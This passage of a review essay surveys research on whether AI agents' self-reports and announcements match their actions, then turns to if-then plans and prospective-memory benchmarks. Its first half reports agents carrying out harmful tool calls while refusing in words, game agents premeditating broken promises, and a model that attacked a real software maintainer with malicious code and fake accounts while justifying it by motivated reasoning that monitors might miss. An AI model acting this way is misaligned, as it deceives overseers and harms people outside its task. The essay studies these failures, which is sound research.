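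The low correlations mean that models' self-descriptions give little information about how one model differs from another. They don't measure how much the models exaggerate, because r stays the same if every model exaggerates equally.

The result for responsiveness is a reason for caution in using models as judges. Self-reports matched the judge models at 0.53 but the human raters at only 0.18. Noise explains some of the difference, since each model's human score rested on a median of 37 ratings, but correcting for noise in both the self-reports and the human ratings raises 0.18 only to 0.26. Perhaps the judges and the tested models learned similar ideas of how a good assistant sounds. If so, a company that checked self-descriptions only against judge models could conclude that the descriptions were accurate when people would disagree. But the difference was only just significant (p = 0.04)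 and this was one trait out of five, so the finding needs repeating.

A model can describe itself wrongly without concealing anything, much as Ben did. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) follows up on the card-game experiments described earlier. The researchers altered the internal activity of four small open-weight models while the models answered questionnaires or played games of risk. Alterations derived from descriptions of risk-loving people shifted the models' self-descriptions in 31 of 40 tests but their behavior in none of 40. Alterations derived from the models' own choices in a particular game changed how they played that game in all 16 tests, but had only weak effects on their self-descriptions, and very little of the change carried over to a different game of risk. In these models, self-description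 and risk-taking seem to depend largely on different internal features.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Some AI agents give false accounts of what they have just done, which can hide real damage and so may do more harm than a false description of their character. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models unethical workplace requests, such as setting up a hiring filter that shows only male candidates. The models had 21 ordinary office tools. The researchers varied the language, the instructions and the social pressure in the request across about 194,000 trials.

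In 16,822 of these trials, the tested model made a tool call that could have changed something. A judge model, o4-mini, classified 86.2% of those cases as plain compliance. In another 8.6%, the tested model carried out the harmful request while refusing or objecting in words. A manager who read only the text might think the model had declined.

The mismatch was concentrated in a few models, with Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout together producing about half of the roughly 1,440 cases. It occurred in 137 of Llama 4 Scout's 272 tool calls of this kind, and in about 1% of GPT-4.1's. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no such calls, so they could not have shown the mismatch.

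The exact rate is uncertain because the judge made mistakes. One of the researchers labeled 83 cases in Portuguese without knowing which model had produced them. By these labels, only two-thirds of the mismatches the judge had flagged were real, and it had missed one in eight of the real ones. When Bonás and colleagues used the labels to adjust the overall rate, it rose to 12.9%, with a range of 4.9% to 24.1%. The adjustment assumes that the judge makes the same errors in Hindi or Mandarin as in Portuguese. Three judge models gave similar rates, from 6.9% to 8.7%, on the same 607 responses, but they may share some of the same errors.

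Few of these cases are clear examples of deception. The category includes objections as well as refusals. In one case, Qwen3-14B attempted a bribe while objecting that bribery was illegal, which doesn't conceal the bribe. The judge also read the model's final message, which can come after the tool call, so many of these refusals may not have been statements of intention. When the researchers replayed the calls in a simulated company, 69% of the mismatched ones changed something, such as a file or a candidate's status, and the rest had no effect.

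To show that a statement was false when the agent made it, a tester needs a record of what the agent planned beforehand. Lumen-bench has no such record.

### Plans, announcements and actions in games

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, collected one by having groups of five AI agents play games in three stages.

1. Each agent privately wrote what it planned to do, what it would announce and how it would react to the others.
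2. The agents took turns announcing their intended actions to the group.
3. Each agent read all the announcements and privately chose an action.

In one of the games, five diners agree to split a bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. Each diner gains $3 if they all order the cheap dish and $2 if they all order the expensive one. If only one orders the expensive dish, that diner gains $6.80, because the others pay most of its price, and the others gain $1.80 each. An agent can profit by encouraging the others to order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one itself.

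Comparing the three records gives four possible patterns.

| Private plan and announcement | Announcement and action | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Honest |
| Same | Different | Impulsive break |
| Different | Different | Premeditated break |
| Different | Same | Planned to mislead, but kept to the announcement |

An impulsive break resembles an honest intention that someone later drops. A premeditated break meets the working definition of insincerity, because the agent had already written down a different plan. (In games with only two actions, breaking the announcement after a conflicting plan always means returning to the plan. In games with more options, an agent can do something that matches neither. The paper's text excludes such cases from premeditated breaks, but its formula would include them.)

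Shi and colleagues tested three models in six games, with ten rounds per group and 20 groups per combination. The table covers groups in which all five agents used the same model. The first figure is the share of announcements that agents broke, and the figure in brackets is the share of those breaks that were already in the agent's private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
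|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's dilemma:** order cheap or expensive, split the bill | 97% (over 99%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (over 99%) |
| **El Farol bar:** going out is fun only if under half go | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| **Tragedy of the commons:** the lake collapses if the group overfishes | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| **Volunteer's dilemma:** someone must give up a reward or all lose | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
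| **Public goods:** pay tokens into a shared pool | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| **Weakest link:** the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Honesty depended heavily on the game. Claude never broke an announcement in the weakest-link game, where misleading the others brings no advantage, but it broke 62% of its announcements in the volunteer's dilemma. Llama's rate ranged from 10% to 99% across games. A test based on one game would therefore give a poor estimate of how honest a model is in general.

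Averaged over all 18 combinations, agents broke 49% of their announcements, and about 79% of those breaks were already in the agent's private plan. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteer's dilemma. It rarely planned to mislead, but often changed its action in the final stage, after it had read the other announcements and could see whether another agent was offering to volunteer. It may therefore have changed its mind after making a sincere announcement.

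When an agent's private plan differed from its announcement, the agent broke the announcement 90% of the time, compared with 17% when the two matched. An operator who could read both texts could therefore tell in advance which announcements to distrust.

Part of that accuracy comes from the experiment's design. At the final stage, the prompt included each agent's private plan again, so the plan also served as an instruction. The prompts also encouraged agents to announce one thing and do another. They included an instruction to maximize the agent's outcome, separate questions about what it would do and what it would announce, and a note that the final choice was private. Shi and colleagues warn against treating their rates as estimates for agents in real use.

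The share of broken announcements fell from 70% in the first round to 44% in the last, but agents can lower this share by changing what they announce instead of what they do. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round and 6% of them in the second. Its earnings stayed at almost exactly $2 per round, which is what agents earn when everyone orders the expensive dish, so Claude had apparently stopped promising to order the cheap one.

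Agents can also make false announcements without trying to exploit others. In the same game, Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, so nearly everyone earned the best shared outcome of $3. Their announcements were as unreliable as GPT-5.2's, but nobody lost money by believing them.

In mixed groups, believing an announcement could be costly. A single Llama agent tended to order cheaply when the others said they would. In a group with four Claude agents, it earned an average of $0.02 per round, while each of them earned $2.62. Someone who builds a system from several companies' models can't assume that all the models treat announcements as commitments.

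### Announcements that researchers assign

If agents write their own announcements, some may promise more than others and so have more chances to break a promise. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference by assigning the announcements. They told each model what it and the other players had announced, then asked for its action. Nine models played the same six single-round games in groups of three, four or five players. On average, they departed from their assigned announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

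Assigning announcements makes the comparison between models fairer, but the announcements then don't express the models' own intentions. If someone is handed a card that reads "I will order the cheap dish" and then orders the expensive one, they have broken a promise that somebody else made for them. The 56.6% therefore shows how weakly an announcement constrains what a model does, not how often models lie.

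The study also examined whether the models acknowledged breaking their announcements. GPT-5.1 scored the reasoning behind each of 20,428 broken announcements from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant that the reasoning never mentioned the announcement. A score of 4 required an explicit word such as "lie" or "betray", and a 5 required strategic reasoning, for example that nobody would see the choice. For most of the models, the reasoning behind most broken announcements did not acknowledge the break.

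Different prompts may explain why this seems to conflict with the premeditated breaks in the other experiment, where agents often wrote that they would announce one thing and do another. Agents in that experiment were instructed to state both the announcement and the action in their private plans. The models with assigned announcements had no such instruction and may have simply looked for the best move. Leaving the announcement out of the reasoning is also weak evidence that it had no influence, and the scores came from a single judge model.

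### When a model condemns what it goes on to do

Games have small, invented stakes, but in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had internet access, and its cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs.

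In the worst run, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

The model had described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took a summary of the work up to just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Then they either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

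After the researchers added about four pieces of information, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would cause harm and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run even with all 16. It usually stopped only when they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they also said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, which the researchers think may have partly recognized that they were testing its alignment. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

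The experiment doesn't show that Mythos 5 knew the attack was wrong and lied about it. The answers and the attacks came from separate continuations of the same summary, so in the runs where it attacked, the model had not first told anyone that attacking was harmful. The answers were also judgments about the attack, not statements of what the model planned to do. A person can sincerely believe that eating meat is wrong and still order a steak. To test for a false statement of intention, researchers could ask the model what it will do next, then let that same run continue.

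Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the model's training to behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They couldn't test this without details of how Anthropic trained the model. If this explanation is right, models will tend to give reassuring answers about their values even when they aren't trying to reassure anyone.

### Whether private reasoning shows the real plan

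Calling an announcement insincere because it contradicts the private plan assumes that the private plan is the real one. A private plan is also text that a model produced in response to a prompt. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the plan may not reflect the process that led to the action. They therefore describe premeditation as self-reported.

Private reasoning can leave out important information. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which models continued the attack, depending on the model. Someone looking for an admission of harmful intent would have found none in many of the other runs, although the planned attack might still have been visible.

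Reasoning can also contain bad excuses. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project included a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so it was not evidence either way. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a pattern they call motivated reasoning. They also report that, in another incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic's monitoring software would probably not have flagged the behavior, because the model's reasoning appeared to justify it.

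The replays make one part of this harder to interpret, because a model that claims to be in a simulation is correct there, unlike in the July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part of the analysis because it recognized the simulation too often. They still recommend treating harmful behavior in simulations as important evidence, partly because some models also claim to be in a simulation during real use.

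Even if a model's written reasoning is informative today, training could make it less so. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop taking shortcuts and penalizes it whenever its reasoning mentions one. The model can avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them. If it only stops mentioning them, a developer who looks only at the reasoning will think the penalty worked.

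That outcome would look like impression management, but it wouldn't require a wish to impress. Employees who get into trouble for admitting that they skipped a safety check face a similar choice.

A contradiction between an agent's private reasoning and its public statement is much stronger evidence of insincerity than agreement is of sincerity. If an agent privately writes "announce cheap, order expensive", an operator has good reason to distrust its announcement. If the reasoning matches the announcement, the agent may be sincere, or the reasoning may omit whatever will determine the action. In the games, agents still broke 17% of the announcements that matched their plans, and training that penalizes suspicious reasoning could raise that figure.

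A tester can measure how much an agent's reasoning leaves out by first identifying shortcuts from its commands and file changes, then checking how many of them the reasoning mentions. Repeating this after each round of training would show whether the agent is taking fewer shortcuts or just mentioning fewer of them.

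## If-then plans and intentions carried out later

Anna, who meant to give $50 to the food bank but forgot, needed to remember at a moment when she could pay. Psychologists have tested a simple remedy, choosing that moment in advance. AI agents have a similar difficulty when a user asks them to do something later, such as sharing slides once a manager approves them.

### Goal intentions and implementation intentions

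The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer introduced the term "implementation intention" in 1993, and his 1999 article made it widely known. An implementation intention is a plan that ties an act to a cue, in the form "If X happens, I will do Y". A goal intention states only what the person wants to do or achieve.

| Goal intention | Implementation intention |
|---|---|
| I intend to give to the food bank | If I open my banking app on payday, I will send the food bank $50 |
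| I intend to run on Monday | If I get home from work on Monday, I will put on my running shoes |
| I intend to do well on the math test | If I finish one problem, I will start the next one immediately |

The difference between an intention and an if-then plan is partly a matter of degree. "I intend to run on Monday" already includes a time, but it doesn't specify the moment to start. The cue in an if-then plan can also be an obstacle or a feeling, and the response can be to ignore something, such as a plate of snacks.

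Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2020), in *Changing Behavior Using the Model of Action Phases*, describe the usual experiment. One group only hears about the task, a second group forms the goal of doing well, and a third forms the same goal and adds an if-then plan. Because the second and third groups share the goal, a difference between them should come from the plan. But the plan can contain a useful tactic as well as a cue. For example, a plan to move straight on to the next problem teaches a test-taking tactic to a student who had never thought of it.

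### How the plan is supposed to work

Without a plan, the runner who comes home on Monday has to remember that she meant to run, then decide whether she still feels like it. An if-then plan is supposed to help with both. Because she chose the cue in advance, she notices it more readily, and noticing it prompts her to run without deliberating again. Gollwitzer and Oettingen describe this as delegating control of the act to the chosen opportunity.

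To test whether the cue becomes easier to notice, researchers have measured how quickly people recognize words related to it. Keller and colleagues cite 2007 and 2008 work by Webb and Sheeran that found that a plan makes the cue come to mind more easily and strengthens its link with the planned response.

The evidence that the response starts without fresh deliberation comes largely from reaction times. In a 2001 study by Brandstätter and colleagues, students pressed a button when certain numbers appeared while they worked on another task. Those who had made an if-then plan for one of the numbers responded to it faster, even when the other task was demanding. If they had needed to think about the response, the demanding task should have removed this advantage. Bayer and colleagues later found that a cue could speed up a planned response even when the cue appeared too briefly for people to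 see it consciously.

These experiments support both steps, but they measure fractions of a second shortly after people made their plans. Anna would have had to notice payday a week later, with many other things on her mind.

### Pooled effects

Making an if-then plan usually takes a few minutes at most. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, pooled 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect on goal achievement of d = 0.65. If half of a group would act without a plan, an effect of that size raises the share who act to about 76%. The experiments that changed people's intentions changed their behavior by only d = 0.36.

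In 2024, researchers pooled 642 tests of planning and found average effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was something people thought, felt or did. Plans worked better when they had an if-then format, when people were highly motivated, and when people rehearsed them. The benefit of rehearsal fits the idea that a plan works by linking a cue to a response. The benefit of the if-then format suggests that wording matters too, but studies that used this format may also have differed in other ways, such as how closely researchers supervised the planning.

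The 2006 average is probably too high as a forecast for a large program. According to Gollwitzer and Oettingen, the 94 tests had just over 8,000 participants, or about 85 per test. With 85 people in two equal groups, an observed effect has to reach about 0.43 to be statistically significant. Small studies with weaker effects may therefore be missing from the average, as probably happened in research on the question-behavior effect.

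### Flu shots, gym visits and online courses

Large field trials have found much smaller effects. In 2011, Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported an experiment with 3,272 employees of a company that offered free flu shots at work. All the employees received a mailing with the times and places of the clinics. Some mailings also invited them to write down the date, or the date and time, they planned to go.

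Among employees who received no planning prompt, 33.1% got the shot. The share was 1.5 percentage points higher with the date prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and 4.2 points higher with the date-and-time prompt. On the scale used in the pooled studies, a 4.2-point difference is an effect of about 0.10. An effect of 0.65 would have raised the vaccination rate from 33% to about 62%.

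For a health program, 4.2 points is still a good result from one printed line. It may also understate the effect of planning on those who planned, since the mailing only invited people to write down a plan. If a third of them did so, and the prompt had no effect on anyone else, it raised vaccination among the planners by about 13 points.

Carrera and colleagues (2018) found no such benefit at a private gym. They randomly assigned 877 members either to choose the dates and times of their visits for the next two weeks or to record when they had exercised in the previous two weeks. Planning did not increase visits, and the estimated effect was precise enough to rule out a large benefit. Members who planned took it seriously, and most believed that it helped.

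Kizilcec and colleagues (2020) tested planning prompts and other short exercises in 247 online courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford, with about a quarter of a million students. They expected medium to large effects. Planning made students more active in the first few weeks, but it did not raise the share who completed the course.

The trials differ in how often people had to act. A flu shot takes one visit, so planning a single well-chosen moment is enough. A gym member has to act several times in two weeks, and a student has to keep going for months while the cues in the original plan go out of date. The online courses showed an early improvement but none in completion, which fits this explanation.

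Plans should also help most when people would otherwise forget. Most of the women who missed their breast self-examinations said they had forgotten, but a gym member who is working late on Tuesday may remember the plan and still not go. Many gym members probably also knew when they usually went, so choosing dates added little.

The prompts were also weaker than a full implementation intention. Writing "Tuesday, 10 am" sets a time but doesn't link a noticeable event to a response. Laboratory participants often write out an if-then sentence under supervision, and many volunteered because they cared about the goal. These differences and missing studies could both contribute to the contrast between 0.65 and 0.10, but the trials can't show how much each matters.

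### Remembering to act

Anna lacked what psychologists call prospective memory, the ability to remember to carry out an intention when its time or cue arrives. It differs from retrospective memory, which is recalling something when asked. If someone had asked Anna whether she planned to give to the food bank, she would have said yes.

Einstein and McDaniel (1990) distinguished event-based tasks, such as giving a colleague a message when she arrives, from time-based tasks, such as taking a pill at 9 pm. Time-based tasks require people to check the clock, because no event signals the right moment. An if-then plan such as "When the evening news ends, I will take my pill" can turn a time-based task into an event-based one by giving the person an event to notice.

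In 2000, Rendell and Craik introduced a board game, Virtual Week, to study prospective memory. Players move through several simulated days, making everyday choices while having to remember to do certain tasks. The choices matter because prospective memory is hardest when people are busy with something else.

### A simulated week for AI agents

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts the game for AI agents. Its simulated week has 80 steps. At each step, the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and chooses one of three ways to continue. It also sees a menu of possible actions and decides whether any of them is due. The menu includes lures, which are never the right choice.

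The agent has 81 tasks to carry out. Some depend on a time, like taking asthma medication at 21:00, and others on an event, like booking an appointment when a slot opens. For some tasks, the agent has to check a clock, an inbox or another source that it can't see by default. Seven tasks carry over from one day to a later one, and 11 updates cancel, reschedule or change earlier tasks.

The score counts both missed acts and false alarms:

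score = 2 × correct acts / (2 × correct acts + false alarms + missed acts)

An agent that does 50 of the 81 tasks on time, misses 31 and takes 20 actions that aren't due scores 100 / 151, or 66%. An agent can't get a high score by selecting everything, because false alarms lower the score.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight setups. The table shows the average score and total false alarms across the eight models. The share of tasks done on time is approximate because it is calculated from the pooled scores and the false alarms.

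| Setup | Average score | Tasks done on time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent alone** | 60.0% | 55% | 199 |
| **Agent keeps a to-do list** | 62.8% | 55% | 134 |
| **Agent can turn on periodic reminders** | 65.1% | 61% | 178 |
| **Automatic reminder every 60 minutes** | 56.6% | 58% | 422 |
| **Automatic reminder every 30 minutes** | 57.8% | 61% | 489 |
| **Coordinator with three specialist agents** | 45.2% | 42% | 273 |
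| **Same evidence, majority vote** | 37.2% | 48% | 655 |
| **Same evidence, unanimous vote** | 35.3% | 35% | 279 |

The paper's abstract attributes the best average, 65.1%, to an agent using GPT-5.4, but its results show that GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that setup. The 65.1% is the average of all eight models, including small ones.

Even the advantage of optional reminders comes mostly from one model. Qwen3-8B's share of tasks done on time rose from 42.0% to 71.9%, while the other seven models gained an average of 1.5 points, and three of them did worse. Every run also used the same simulated week, so one more correct act changes that share by more than a point. Developers choosing a setup should test it with the model that will use it.

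The voting setups show the trade-off between missed acts and false alarms most clearly, because they applied different rules to the same evidence. Requiring only a majority led to more correct acts than requiring unanimity, but also to more than twice as many false alarms. With automatic reminders every half hour, agents did about as many tasks on time as with optional reminders, but made almost three times as many false alarms.

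The reminders only prompted agents to consider checking hidden sources, such as the inbox. Even with a reminder every half hour, agents carried out 15.8% of the tasks that depended on a hidden source other than the clock. The specialist agents made 1,661 checks, compared with 106 by the agents working alone, but they carried out only 5.0% of these tasks. Checking more often was not enough, because the agents still had to check the right source and act on what they found.

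The trade-off is not fixed, however. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that keeps each pending intention with the evidence for it and decides separately whether to act now. With GPT-4o, it cut missed tasks on PM-Bench from 58% to 37% and false alarms from 24 to 6 per 100 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 52.2% to 76.0%, but there the system also learned from the benchmark's feedback after each simulated day, which the model alone could not do.

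Remembering the intentions accounts for little of this gain. When Bei and colleagues made the system discard its pending intentions at every new event, its scores with two Claude models fell by only about two points. The agents could still read the earlier conversation, so the improvement may have come mainly from judging more carefully when to act.

None of these experiments used the newest models, which may do considerably better. Liu and Gabriel didn't test people on PM-Bench, so the scores don't show whether agents are more forgetful than humans.

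### Knowing something and acting on it

An agent may fail to act because it has lost the earlier information or because it still has the information but doesn't use it at the right time. In *TriggerBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these failures. In one dialogue, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things and later writes "I've arrived," at which point a good assistant would remind the user about the cello.

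When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly about such facts, it answered at least 98% of the questions correctly, even in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. When they didn't ask, it gave the necessary reminder in over 90% of the shortest conversations but in less than 40% of the longest. The model could still find the information but often didn't connect it with what was happening.

The user never asked for a reminder, so these cases test whether a model notices a risk rather than whether it carries out an intention. The researchers also tested a version in which the user does ask for one. For GPT-4.1 on tasks like the cello, this raised correct reminders from 57.4% to 100%. Once the risk had passed, though, the model correctly stayed silent in 73.2% of cases, down from 82.4%. As on PM-Bench, the model acted more often both when it should have and when it shouldn't have.

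The request helped without naming a cue, so it was closer to a goal intention than to an if-then plan. Models did much better on tasks about following a user's rules, where the later message usually repeated words from the rule. GPT-4o still handled about 90% of these tasks at 100,000 tokens. The two kinds of task also differ in other ways, but the repeated words may be why models did better, so an if-then plan might help if it describes its cue in the words the agent will later see.

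### Formatting instructions under load

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested shorter delays. Mittal asked three models to write in a particular format, such as using all capitals or ending with an exact phrase. Mittal then added other tasks to the same prompt, including math problems, and used software to check whether the whole reply still had the right format.

| Prompt | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
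|---|---|---|---|
| Writing task only | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Writing task and one math problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Writing task and five math problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| Five math problems with a reminder of the format | 92.6% | 100% | 98.1% |

Compliance fell most for instructions about the end of the reply. When one math problem was added, DeepSeek's compliance with the instruction to end on a given phrase fell by 50 percentage points, while compliance with instructions to avoid certain words barely changed. Mittal compares this with prospective memory in people. A model can apply "never use this word" continuously, but it has to remember the closing phrase after a long stretch of other work.

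Part of the drop may come from ambiguity instead. Suppose a prompt asks for an essay that ends with "Any other questions?" and then adds a math problem. A model could reasonably end the essay with the phrase and then solve the problem. The software would count this as a failure because the phrase is not at the end of the reply.

The reminder's success is also hard to interpret. The prompts with a reminder put the format under a prominent heading at the top, asked the model again at the end to follow its instructions, and left out the original writing task. Models often did better on these prompts than on the writing task alone, which suggests that the prompts were easier for other reasons.

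A second experiment is a fairer comparison because it varied only whether the prompt included the closing reminder. The reminder raised compliance by an average of 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. Most of these prompts combined several formatting instructions, and the effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20. Each combination had only ten prompts, so much of that variation could be chance. Mittal's results show that a clearer, simpler prompt can restore compliance, but they are weak evidence that a reminder alone can.

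### Reminders and software triggers

A reminder and a software trigger can each do part of what an if-then plan does, but they leave different parts to the person or agent.

| Method | What notices the cue | What starts the act |
|---|---|---|
| **A person's if-then plan** | The person | The link the person formed in advance |
| **A reminder** | Whoever or whatever sends it | The person or agent, after reading it |
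| **An if-then plan in an agent's context** | The model, when it next produces output | The model |
| **A software trigger** | A program | The program, or an agent that it wakes |

An alarm at 9 pm saves someone from having to notice the time, though they can still turn it off and go to bed. An if-then plan has to work without such outside help. Scheduled reminders, like the plan reminders in Liu and colleagues' coding experiments, are even less like an if-then plan because they come every few steps whether or not the cue has appeared.

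Some tasks require a scheduler because a written plan can't start an agent that isn't running. But success with a scheduler mostly shows that the scheduling software works, and is poor evidence that the agent can remember an intention.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compared several ways of giving an agent the same information. The agent managed a purchasing project whose steps had to be done in a certain order. A simulated user requested the steps one at a time, changed the plan halfway through and sometimes mentioned a step that was already finished. A run succeeded only if the agent carried out every eligible step the user requested and did nothing it shouldn't have.

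| What the agent received | Success without step-by-step reasoning | Success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 80% |
| Instruction at each turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% |
| Instruction, with software blocking wrong actions | 98% | 95% |

The figures are for Qwen3-235B on projects with ten steps. Without reasoning, the model sometimes repeated a finished step even while noting that the checklist marked it done. An instruction about the current request worked much better than an accurate list that the model had to interpret. With reasoning, the model made fewer such mistakes, so the instructions had less to fix.

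The blocking software can refuse a wrong action but can't make the agent take a right one, so it is not a trigger. It works best when the right answer follows from a clear record, such as whether a step is finished. On PM-Bench, the software had to judge from a written scene whether a task was due. Qwen3-235B scored 77% when it was shown the record, compared with 70% to 72% with the versions that gave instructions or blocked actions. A smaller model scored 55% with one form of blocking, compared with 63% with the conversation alone. That form of blocking refused about 22 actions per run, and 17 of them had been due.

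Without reasoning, the agent succeeded 70% of the time with a to-do list it wrote itself, compared with 55% with the accurate checklist. Writing down a commitment may affect a model's later actions more than reading the same information does, just as forming a plan is thought to affect what people do later. But the agent also had to update its own list in its replies, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that extra work from the effect of writing the list.

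Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, came closer to building if-then plans into software. Their system records each intention as a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or canceled). Program code checks clock times, and the language model determines whether an event has happened. With this system, DeepSeek-Chat's score on PM-Bench rose from 67.7% to 82.9%.

The system also updates intentions when plans change and prompts the model to check hidden sources, so the gain can't be attributed to the if-then format. Zhao and Wu conclude that small models using their system beat the best published setup for large models, since two of them scored 66.2% and 70.1% against 65.1%. But the 65.1% is an average across eight models, and GPT-5.4's own score was 79.1%.

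### A missing test of if-then wording

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI agent carries out an if-then plan more reliably than the same intention worded as a goal. The closest is *TOD-ProcBench* (Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025), which gave six models customer-service instructions in three formats: nested if-then rules, if-then rules listed separately, and conditions and actions in a structured data format.

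The models had to pick the relevant rule and the next action. Nested rules worked best for three models, separate rules for two and structured data for one. All three formats paired each condition with an action, so the comparison doesn't test whether if-then wording works better than a plain goal. The rules also applied to the current conversation, and the models didn't have to remember an intention until a later cue.

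A useful test would have to separate the effect of the if-then wording from the effect of the information it adds. "Update the release notes" leaves the timing open, while "If the tests pass, update the release notes" specifies it. If the second version works better, the agent may have benefited only from knowing when to act. A third version could give the same information without the if-then form, such as "Update the release notes. The right time is after the tests pass."

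Researchers should also try each version in situations that resemble the cue, such as a run in which only some tests pass. Otherwise, a wording that makes the agent update the notes at every opportunity would look best.
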